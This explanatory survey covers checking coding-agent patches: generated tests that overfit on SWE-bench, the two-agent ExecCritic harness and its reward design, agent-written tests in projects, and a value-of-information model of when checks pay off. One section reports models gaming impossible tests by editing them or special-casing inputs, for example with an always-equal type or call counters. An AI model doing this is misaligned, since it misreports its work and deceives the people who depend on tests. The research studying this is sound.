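*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how often a patch passes a generated test but is still wrong. One system wrote patches for 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and another system using the same model wrote tests from the same issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. Not all of these errors come from both systems misunderstanding the issue in the same way, because a test can also be too narrow by accident.

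Revising the patches against the generated tests slightly worsened the problem. Of the 220 Claude patches that had failed their test, 22 passed it after revision, but 14 of those were still wrong. Hiding the test from the model didn't solve the problem, since 13 of the 18 patches that newly passed were wrong.

One of these cases involved Django's admin pages, which displayed JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked only one ordinary value. The revised patch converted values to JSON and passed that test, but it displayed a blank whenever the conversion failed. A hidden test included a value that can't be converted and required the page to show it unchanged.

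Both models are old, as are those in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025). In that study, between 17% and 26% of SWE-agent's patches passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the official tests. The official tests also miss errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified, and 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. The share of passing patches that are wrong may therefore be higher than these experiments suggest.

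### How good are the tests of newer models?

A generated test is usually expected to fail on the faulty code and pass after the human repair. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the harder requirement that the test also pass on correct patches and fail on wrong ones, using 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the test met the usual standard and gave the right result for every patch.

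| Model | Meets the usual standard | Wrong patches that failed the test | Correct patches that passed the test | No errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column makes the agents' tests look worse than they are, because a single error in judging a task's patches counts as a failure, and each task has an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks for which most agents could easily write a test.

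About half of the correct patches failed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. This is the more worrying result, because an agent that trusted such a test would rewrite correct code. The high figures for wrong patches are also less impressive than they seem, because a broken test that fails on everything would score 100% in that column.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for the web server Caddy that had both kinds of error. Caddy refused to start if a user listed several addresses under one of its settings. The test failed on the buggy code and passed on the human repair, so it met the usual standard. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so a wrong patch passed. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require, so a correct patch failed. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting, so reading it more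 carefully wouldn't have settled either question.

### A separate agent for the test

Tao and colleagues built ExecCritic to keep the repair from influencing the test. It uses two agents and a harness:

1. The Test agent reads the issue and the original code, but no patch. It writes a test, the exact command to run it, and a short description of the behaviour that the test is meant to check.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code, where it has to fail, and the failure has to come from the program's behaviour. A missing package or a broken command doesn't count. The Test agent has up to five attempts.
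3. The harness freezes the first test that qualifies.
4. The Repair agent writes a first patch without any feedback from this test. The harness then runs the frozen test on the patch. If it passes, the harness submits the patch.
5. If the test fails, the Repair agent receives the output and can revise its patch up to five times. It may change only source code, and it can't see the code of the test.

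A qualifying test must fail on the original code, but it can still be wrong, because a test that requires something irrelevant will also fail there. The Repair agent may therefore submit its patch despite a failing test if it thinks the test is wrong. When no test qualifies, the harness submits the first patch.

In one successful case, a Django task required an internal function to reject any value of the wrong type for an argument called `real_apps`. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was "truthy". Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch did not check its type. The frozen test called the function with an empty list and failed because the function raised no error. The Repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

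The agents work in separate contexts and are allowed to change different files, but they are only partly independent because both start from the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and can misread an issue in the same way.

### How the two agents learn

Tao and colleagues trained the two roles separately. The Test agent first learned from 5,000 trajectories of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. For each new test, the training system ran the test on the original code, on the human repair, and on up to eight other patches already known to be correct or wrong. It then computed the balanced accuracy

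BA = ½ (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

and assigned a reward:

| Result of the Test agent's work | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the original code or fails on the human repair | 0 |
| The test fails on the original code and passes on the human repair, with BA below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with BA from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
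| The same, with BA of exactly 1 | 1.0 |

Because balanced accuracy averages the two shares, a test that failed on every patch would score only 0.5, even though it would catch all the wrong ones. The human repair and the labelled patches are available only in training and for later analysis, and the Test agent never sees them.

For the Repair agent, the training system picked one of the official tests for each practice task and used it as the frozen test. The reward depended on this test and on the full set of official tests:

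| Result of the Repair agent's work | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid patch, or a patch that changes a test | 0 |
| A usable patch that fails the frozen test | 0.1 |
| A patch that passes the frozen test but fails the official set | 0.2 |
| A patch that passes both after at least one revision | 1.0 |
| A first patch that passes both | 1.5 |

The large step from 0.2 to 1.0 gives the agent a reason to solve the whole task and not just pass the one test it gets feedback from. The extra 0.5 for a correct first patch discourages it from submitting an unfinished patch and waiting for the test output. Removing this bonus lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by the first patch from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the final resolve rate from 72.6% to 71.4%.

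### What the tests added

The next table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs of the Repair agent. The second column shows how many of the tests failed on the original code and passed on the human repair.

| Source of the frozen test | Tests that meet the usual standard | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
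| Untrained Test agent | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Test agent | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained Repair agent did worse with tests from the untrained Test agent than with no tests. A passing test ends the run and leaves the first patch unchanged, so the loss must come from failing tests that led the Repair agent to replace correct patches. Tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, raised the same agent's rate from 61.2% to 65.3%. Because the Repair agent was the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that test quality determines whether the feedback helps.

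Training both roles raised the rate from 61.2% to 72.6%, but most of that gain came from repair training. Repair training alone raised the rate by 7.1 points, to 68.3%, before the harness had run any generated tests. The trained Test agent's tests then added the other 4.3 points. Counted in the opposite order, those tests added 2.9 points with the untrained Repair agent, and repair training added another 8.5. Tests therefore account for between a quarter and two fifths of the improvement, depending on the order.

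Some of the repair training was also ordinary practice at fixing bugs. A Repair agent trained without test feedback solved 68.7% of tasks with its first patch and 70.3% after revising against the trained Test agent's tests. Practice with a frozen test therefore added another 2.3 percentage points to the final rate.

These gains took extra computation, and Tao and colleagues didn't compare them with other ways of using it, such as a second independent attempt at each task. The revisions were short, with the Repair agent taking 13 more turns on average in the 120 trajectories that entered the revision stage with both trained agents. Writing the test can take up to 60 more turns per task.

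The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of having a separate agent, because no condition in the table has a single agent write an equally good test alongside its own patch. The untrained Test agent was as separate as the trained one, yet its tests did harm, so separation alone isn't enough.

ExecCritic also helps stronger models, but the gain varies by benchmark. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, generated tests raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although feedback from the hidden tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test covers too little of a Pro task. The median Pro task has three hidden tests that the original code fails, compared with one on Verified. Their explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

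The Test agent was trained only on Python, and its skill carries over unevenly to other languages. The share of its tests that met the usual standard was 62.2% in Python, 66.7% in Rust, 58.3% in C++, 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java.

### Passing the test without doing the task

The agents described so far made honest mistakes. An agent can also get a test to pass by changing the test, or by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

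On an ordinary task, it can be hard to tell special-casing from a clumsy repair. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task. In some tasks they changed one expected value, so that a prime-number function might have to report that 7 is not prime to pass. In others they added a second assertion that contradicts the first. In the prompt, they told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. No honest solution can pass the altered tests, so any agent that passes them has cheated.

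GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and on 54% of those with contradictory assertions. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the contradictory ones. Cheating was much rarer on short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the tasks with one changed value. The models couldn't succeed honestly on any of these tasks, so the figures don't show how often they cheat on normal ones.

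When Claude models cheated on contradictory SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created a value type that compares as equal to any text, so two contradictory assertions both passed. Other models wrote code that counted how often a function had run and returned a different answer the second time.

Newer models don't always cheat less. On impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Whenever these models cheated, they special-cased the tests. On the tasks with one changed value, Sonnet's rate was 43%, compared with 2.9% for the older GPT-5, although the two experiments used different harnesses. One sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case tests cut its cheats from 22 to 1 on 60 of these tasks.

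Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating:

- **Read-only tests.** These stop an agent from editing the tests, which helped most with models like Opus 4.1. They don't stop special-casing.
- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- **Stricter instructions.** GPT-5 cheated on 92% of contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, and on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests.
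- **A way out.** When agents could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Letting agents submit several times raised their average score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. A repair loop that keeps returning the same failure gives the model more chances to either fix the code or fit it to the test.

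ExecCritic's frozen test has the same strengths and weaknesses as a read-only one. The Repair agent can't weaken the test, because the harness applies its own copy to a clean version of the project each time. The agent could still special-case the test, because it sees the test's output, though not its code. In one published example, from the documentation tool Sphinx, that output included the exact text the test expected. The agent could have made the code return that text for that input and left the bug in place. Instead, it traced the wrong text to the function that produced it and fixed that function.

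Freezing the test also preserves any mistake in it. If the Test agent has misread the issue, every revision is checked against the same wrong test, and the Repair agent can only get past it by submitting the patch anyway. This option is similar to the one in ImpossibleBench, and it works only if the model can tell a bad test from a bad patch. In the experiment with the untrained Test agent, the Repair agent had this option and still solved fewer tasks.

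### Agent-written tests in open-source projects

Once a project accepts a test that an agent wrote, later agents run it with the other existing tests to check whether they have broken anything. It then serves to detect future changes in the code, and a test for that purpose is easier to get right than one for behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Human developers have usually reviewed it too.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of such tests, covers 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) accepted by 391 Java projects. Of these, 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent. Pull requests changed test code about equally often with an agent (60.1%) and without one (59.4%), but projects that use agents may also differ in how much they test. For changes of the same size within the same project, the odds of a change to test code were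 1.65 times higher with an agent.

Pull requests with an agent added new tests more often than those without one, and modified or deleted old tests less often. Their new tests were also more likely to check the result. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests exercised. When a pull request contained only tests, those from agents covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but this figure comes from only 11 projects.

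Other studies mostly agree that agents' tests are about as good as human ones. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) analyzed 2,232 test-related commits and found that agents' tests were longer, had more assertions and simpler logic, and increased coverage about as much as human tests did. Coverage shows only that a test runs a line, not that it would catch a mistake there. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) goes further, using mutation testing (the planted errors used in LLMLOOP) and two other kinds of assessment. Claude's tests were roughly as good as those in two collections of human-written tests.

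A test that an agent writes doesn't always increase coverage. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that 49.6% of those that changed code also changed tests. When agents changed both, their tests increased coverage in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In the rest, either the existing tests already covered the new lines or the agent's tests also missed them.

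The evidence on finer points of quality is weak. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) scanned 179,732 Python test files written by agents and 24,941 written by humans, without running them. The agents' files tested nearly twice as many kinds of edge case, such as zero, empty lists and missing values. They also contained more code that can make a test fail at random, such as calls to random-number functions. The scanner didn't recognise the plain `assert` statements that are standard in pytest, and it found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. The researchers acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison of the assertions.

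The tendency to add tests and leave old ones alone may become a problem as projects age. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair tests that failed after a code change, but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. Unlike a failing test, an outdated test that passes gives the agent no error to act on, so an agent in a ReAct loop will find it only if it reads the test and compares it with what the code is now supposed to do.

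## When is a check worth its cost?

A check can pass a wrong patch, or fail a correct one and lead the agent to rewrite it. A simple model illustrates how these two errors trade off. It doesn't describe any real agent, but it helps make sense of the mixed results so far.

### The model

An agent has written a patch that is correct with probability p. It can submit the patch immediately or run one check first. The check passes a correct patch with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. If the patch passes, the agent submits it. If it fails, the agent revises it once and submits the result, which is correct with probability r.

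| Patch | Check | Probability | Chance that the agent submits a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | pa | 1 |
| Correct | Fails | p(1 − a) | r |
| Wrong | Passes | (1 − p)b | 0 |
| Wrong | Fails | (1 − p)(1 − b) | r |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the success rate with the check:

pa + p(1 − a)r + (1 − p)(1 − b)r

Without the check, the success rate is p. The difference is the gain from the check:

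G = (1 − p)(1 − b)r − p(1 − a)(1 − r)

- (1 − p)(1 − b)r is the probability that the patch was wrong, the check caught it, and the revision fixed it.
- p(1 − a)(1 − r) is the probability that the patch was correct, the check failed it anyway, and the revision broke it.

Wrong patches that pass don't appear in the formula, because the agent would have submitted them anyway.

The check is worth running if G is greater than its cost c, measured in the same unit. If a correct patch is worth $10 and the check costs 5 cents, then c is 0.005, so the check has to raise the success rate by more than half a percentage point. The cost should include waiting time, the tokens needed to read the output, and the revisions that follow failed checks.

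### A weak test and a perfect one

Let p be 0.65 and r be 0.5. A weak test that the agent wrote itself might pass 95% of correct patches and 90% of wrong ones, so a = 0.95 and b = 0.90:

G = 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.65 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0175 − 0.01625 = 0.00125

Out of 1,000 patches, the test leads to about 17 repairs and 16 breakages, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. If a correct patch is worth $10, the test is worth about one cent per patch.

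A perfect test passes every correct patch and no wrong ones, so a = 1 and b = 0:

G = 0.35 × 1 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.175

This is a gain of 17.5 points, worth $1.75 per patch. Most of the difference comes from catching more wrong patches. If the weak test had no false alarms but b stayed at 0.90, its gain would rise only to 1.75 points.

Meta's agent was close to the perfect case because it could run the tests that determined whether it had succeeded, while the SWE-bench agents were closer to the weak case.

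### Four kinds of tool

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of tool, again with p = 0.65 and r = 0.5. The values of a and b for the first three rows are guesses. Those for the generated tests come from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| Check | a | b | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter, serious errors only | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.2 |
| Type checker, well-typed code | 0.98 | 0.90 | +1.1 |
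| Full suite of existing tests | 0.97 | 0.75 | +3.4 |
| Generated test, untrained model | 0.68 | 0.30 | +1.9 |
| Generated test, trained model | 0.80 | 0.126 | +8.8 |

A linter helps little because it misses the errors in most incorrect programs. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, tried to predict from Pylint's output whether programs were correct. For one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the predictions scored between 52.8 and 61.2 on three benchmarks, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They estimate that about 78% of incorrect programs have logical errors, which a linter isn't designed to find. But a linter takes so little compute that even a gain of 0.2 points can justify running it.

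The value of a type checker depends heavily on the project. *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection* (2025) notes that PyInder, an advanced Python type checker, raised tens of thousands of warnings but identified only 34 real type errors. If a project already has such warnings and the harness counts any warning as a failure, every patch fails. Then a and b are both 0, and the formula gives r − p, a loss of 15 points. Counting only new warnings avoids most of this loss.

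A full test suite often has no test for the reported bug, which keeps b high. Even carefully built suites reject some correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on reviving old software with coding agents, reports an audit that found 28 defects in the project's own checks. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work.

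The figures for generated tests come from Mohsin and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write both a patch and a test. The reward depended partly on how many deliberately faulty versions of the patch the test rejected. They then ran the model's tests on a fixed set of correct and wrong patches. Tests the model wrote before training caught 70% of the wrong patches, compared with the 25% assumed for the full suite. The table still shows a smaller gain for the generated tests than for the full suite, because they also rejected 32% of the correct patches. An agent using them would have to revise 45% of its patches to gain 1.9 points, so the extra work could easily outweigh the benefit.

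### When false alarms do harm

If a check is equally likely to pass correct and wrong patches, a equals b and the formula reduces to

G = (1 − b)(r − p)

Each failure then leads the agent to replace a patch that is correct with probability p with one that is correct with probability r, which does harm when r is less than p. Something similar may explain a result in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), where models revised their code in response to signs of their own uncertainty. This lowered the success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 3.2 to 9.7 points in every configuration. Revising in response to test results was the only method that reliably helped all the models.

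We can also use the formula to find how often a failed check has to be right. Let π be the share of failures in which the patch was wrong. With a single r, the gain is positive only if π is greater than 1 − r, which is 50% in these examples. For the weak test, π is 52%, so the gain is barely positive.

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a more general condition. A revision may fix wrong answers at one rate, R, and damage correct ones at another, D. Revising flagged answers then helps only if

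π > D / (R + D)

Hegde tested this on school mathematics problems with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. A detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were correct. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers and broke 50 of the correct ones, a net gain of eight. Under the condition, retrying helps only if more than 85.9% of flagged answers are wrong, and 87.6% were. Hegde estimates that, with the same number of retries, either a perfect detector or twice the repair rate would have produced a net gain of about 66 answers. A coding agent probably breaks less correct work when it retries, because it usually edits its patch instead of starting again.

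Separate rates are especially important for static analysis. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 433 alerts from an analyser at Tencent and found that 328 were false. With that mix of alerts, automatic revision fixes more code than it breaks only if it breaks correct code less than about a third as often as it fixes faulty code. Adding an unnecessary check for a missing value could meet this condition, but rewriting a working database query might not.

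An alternative is to filter the alerts first. Methods that combine a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real alarms. The techniques Du and colleagues tested cost at most $0.12 per alert, while a developer needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect one.

### Why stronger models gain less

As p rises, the agent writes fewer wrong patches that the check can catch and more correct patches that it can wrongly reject. The table shows the gain in percentage points for three values of p, with r still at 0.5.

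| Check | p = 0.65 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | +0.1 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Generated test, trained model | +8.8 | +0.7 | −4.6 |
| Perfect test | +17.5 | +10.0 | +5.0 |

Only the perfect test still helps at p = 0.90, and its gain has fallen by more than two thirds. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a similar effect in tools that look for invented citations. Checking with a language model is worthwhile mainly where invented citations are common, or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

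However, a stronger model is usually better at revising too. If p rises to 0.80 and r to 0.7, the trained model's test adds 7.4 points, not much less than at p = 0.65. This may be one reason the measured gains from test feedback don't fall steadily as models improve.

### The value of information

The model is a special case of an older idea from decision theory, the value of information. This is the expected benefit of deciding after seeing a result, minus the expected benefit of deciding without it. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, treats choosing an information source as maximising this value minus the cost of obtaining the information.

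Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents a theorem whose best-known proof is by the statistician I. J. Good. If eₖ are the possible results of an experiment and Aⱼ the available actions, then

Σₖ Pr(eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ)

where EU is expected utility. The left side is the value of choosing the best action after each result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Free information therefore never lowers expected utility, and it raises it if some possible result would change the best action.

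This seems to contradict the negative gains in the tables. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker will choose the best action after seeing the result, as Skyrms points out, whereas the agent in the model revises after every failure. Let F be the probability that the check fails, and q the probability that a patch is correct given that it failed. The formula for the gain can then be written as

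G = F(r − q)

An optimal agent revises only if r is greater than q. With the weak test at p = 0.80, a failure lowers the probability that the patch is correct from 80% to 67%, but a revision would be correct only 50% of the time, so the agent should keep its patch. The test provides some information, but no result would change what the agent does. Marschak calls such an inquiry "useless", and even a small fee for it would be wasted.

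Useful information can also cost more than it is worth. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), testing a source cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Choosing among several checks with different costs resembles the Pandora's box problem, in which an agent pays to open boxes with uncertain prizes. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives language models a version of this problem.

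### What the model leaves out

The model allows only one check and one revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes repeated rounds with a recursion. The success rate after each round depends on the rate before it, the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. In the notation used here,

pₜ = pₜ₋₁[a + (1 − a)r] + (1 − pₜ₋₁)(1 − b)r

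With the weak test, the success rate would rise from 65% to at most 66.7%, no matter how many rounds the agent ran. With the trained model's test, it would level off at about 81%. Both figures optimistically assume that errors are independent between rounds, but a test that has passed a wrong patch will usually pass it again.

Mohsin and colleagues found that repeated checking can achieve little. Their agent audited its own patch up to three times per issue, and 78% to 85% of the audits changed no code. It solved 184 of 500 SWE-bench Verified issues and used 4.6 times as many steps as a single-attempt procedure, which solved 189.

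A failed check may also help the agent find the fault, which makes r depend on the check's output. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired far more failures when it was told which tests had failed. With p = 0.65 and a perfect test, that difference in r would raise the gain from 5.9 to 15.6 points. But long output can make the agent perform worse, as it did for SWE-agent. Marschak proves that garbling information can't make it more valuable, but the proof assumes that using information costs nothing, which isn't true of a language model.

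Correlated errors make it risky to borrow a and b from another experiment. The relevant b is the rate at which the test passes this agent's own wrong patches, and it will be high if the patch and the test rest on the same misunderstanding. Rejection rates varied even for patches from other sources. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of patches with familiar kinds of planted error, but only 74% of genuine failed repairs by other models.

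The model also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent delivers nothing or releases a patch that deletes customer data. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) distinguishes these outcomes by assigning a value V to a verified success and a loss L to a fault that passes the check. If an agent has a perfect test but can never repair the faults the test catches, the formula gives a gain of zero. The test could still keep 35 of every 100 patches from causing harm if the agent is allowed to withhold them.

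High stakes don't always make a check more valuable, though. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a possibly false belief, check it first, or abstain. The agent should act whatever the check finds if a mistake would do little enough harm, and abstain even after a good result if a mistake would do enough harm. An unreliable check is therefore worth running only between these extremes. A pass from the weak test raises the probability that a patch is correct only from 65% to 66%, so if 65% is too low to release a change to a payment system, 66% almost certainly is too.

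## Do models call tools when they need them?

An agent in a ReAct loop has to decide whether a check's expected benefit justifies the time and compute it takes before seeing the result. Several experiments have measured how well models make this decision. Most use calculators and search engines, because researchers can easily run every question with and without these tools and compare the answers.

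### Free choice and the best choice in hindsight

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines need, utility and affordability separately. A model's score on question x is s₀(x) without a tool and s₁(x) with it, both between 0 and 1.

- The model needs the tool if s₀(x) is below an acceptable level.
- The tool's utility is Δ(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x), which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse.
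- The call is affordable if Δ(x) is worth more than the call costs. With a budget of K calls, the best plan is to spend them on the K questions with the largest positive Δ(x).

Utility can't exceed 1 − s₀(x), so a model that already answers perfectly can't gain anything from a tool. But a model can need a calculator and still not benefit from it, for example if it enters the wrong calculation.

Seven models answered every question three times: without the tool, with a forced tool call, and with a free choice of whether to call it. In one of the six tasks, they wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. Another language model checked the claims in each paragraph, and the score is the share of claims that were correct. The last column of the table is based on the better of the unaided and forced answers to each question. The percentages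 show how often the model searched or should have searched.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Free choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
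| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

No real agent could reach the scores in the last column, because that column picks the better of two answers after both are scored. Picking the better of two unaided answers to each question would also raise a model's score, so part of GPT-5.5's gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably noise. Other gaps are harder to explain as noise. For example, Mistral never searched and scored 0.70, although searching every time would have raised its score to 0.83.

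Most of the harm from searching occurred on questions the model didn't need to search for. Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B gave good answers (scoring at least 0.9) to 150 of the 500 questions. Forcing it to search moved 32% of those answers into a lower band and 44% of the 350 weaker answers into a higher one. Random variation accounts for some of both figures, since an answer in the top band can only move down.

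One question in this task was about "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and all of its claims were correct. With search, it retrieved pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote about the club instead. Its score fell to 0.58.

GPT-5.5 had the same problem with 314 short factual questions. It answered 65% correctly without search and 57% with a forced search. The hindsight score shows that searching corrected 11% of the answers, so it must have turned about 19% from right to wrong. When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it searched on 49% of the questions and answered 66% correctly.

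Calculators are more reliable than search engines, but models can still misuse them. On school mathematics problems with very large numbers, forcing Mistral to use a calculator cut its score from 52% to 28%, because the model still had to choose the right calculation and use the result correctly. On plain multiplication, the calculator did little harm to most models, but they often called it when they didn't need it. GPT-5.5 answered 99% of one set of problems correctly without the calculator, yet used it on 66% of them when it was available.

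Models also miss useful calls. In a repeat of the first task with a different search engine, searching would have improved GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 173 questions. The model searched on 79 of them, and on 65 others where searching didn't help.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without mentioning a particular tool. The answers depended on how the question was worded and didn't reliably predict what the models did. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help.

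Budgets didn't work well either. Most models exceeded their budget even when the prompt stated how much of it each call used and how many calls were left. When models had to work out the remaining number of calls themselves, none stayed within budget. The small coding agent that exceeded its budget of one test run seems to have been typical, so the harness should enforce such limits.

### Asking for fewer calls

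Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built the When2Tool benchmark to study this decision. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and easy, medium and hard tasks. Six cover calculations, six factual knowledge, and six procedures with many steps. Three of the 18 require a chain of three dependent calls.

In the environment closest to a coding agent's work, the model has to give the output of a Python program and has a tool that can run it. An easy task is `print(len('hello'))`. A hard one starts with 27, halves even numbers, replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The answer is 111, and a single mistake in working it out would make it wrong.

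Without tools, six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families solved an average of 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones. When given tools but no instruction about when to use them, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

Sun and colleagues count this as tool overuse. That is convincing for Llama-3.3-70B, which could solve about three quarters of the easy tasks without tools and still made two calls per task. But Qwen3-1.7B could solve only 37% of them without tools, so many of its calls were probably necessary.

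Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. A stronger prompt, which described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly, reduced calls by an average of 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and by 11.1 on hard ones. The accuracy loss per avoided call was nearly three times as large on hard tasks as on easy ones, because the prompt also suppressed calls that the models needed.

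Most of the accuracy loss was in the three smaller Qwen models. Qwen3-14B made about half as many calls, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Qwen3-32B made 20% fewer calls and lost less than one point. Both Llama models became slightly more accurate, probably because many of the calls they dropped were redundant. A prompt like this may therefore be safe for some models, but a developer would have to test it on each one.

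### Reasoning before the decision

In another condition, the model had to reason about whether it could solve the task directly and then act on its assessment. This is a direct test of the ReAct idea, because the model writes a thought about the next action before choosing it.

Reasoning made the Qwen models more selective about calling tools. When the prompt didn't ask them to save calls, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls with reasoning than without and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-4B made 52% fewer and lost 5.8 points. The "sparingly" prompt gives the fairest comparison, because Qwen3-14B made about 1,030 calls with or without reasoning. It solved 85.5% of the tasks with reasoning and 77.3% without, so reasoning helped it choose better which tasks to use those calls on.

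Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. In 2,250 tasks, the 8B model made two tool calls and the 70B model made none. Both wrote that they would call a tool without then producing a valid call. This is a failure of format more than of judgement, and a harness could detect it. It also shows that an instruction to think first can break tool calling in a model that wasn't trained to combine thinking with tool calls.

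Reasoning helped the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, most on the chained tasks, where its accuracy rose from 21.2% to 55.7% and its tool calls fell from 1,180 to 345. In Yao and colleagues' ReAct experiments, thoughts also helped more on tasks that took many actions.

### Predicting need from inside the model

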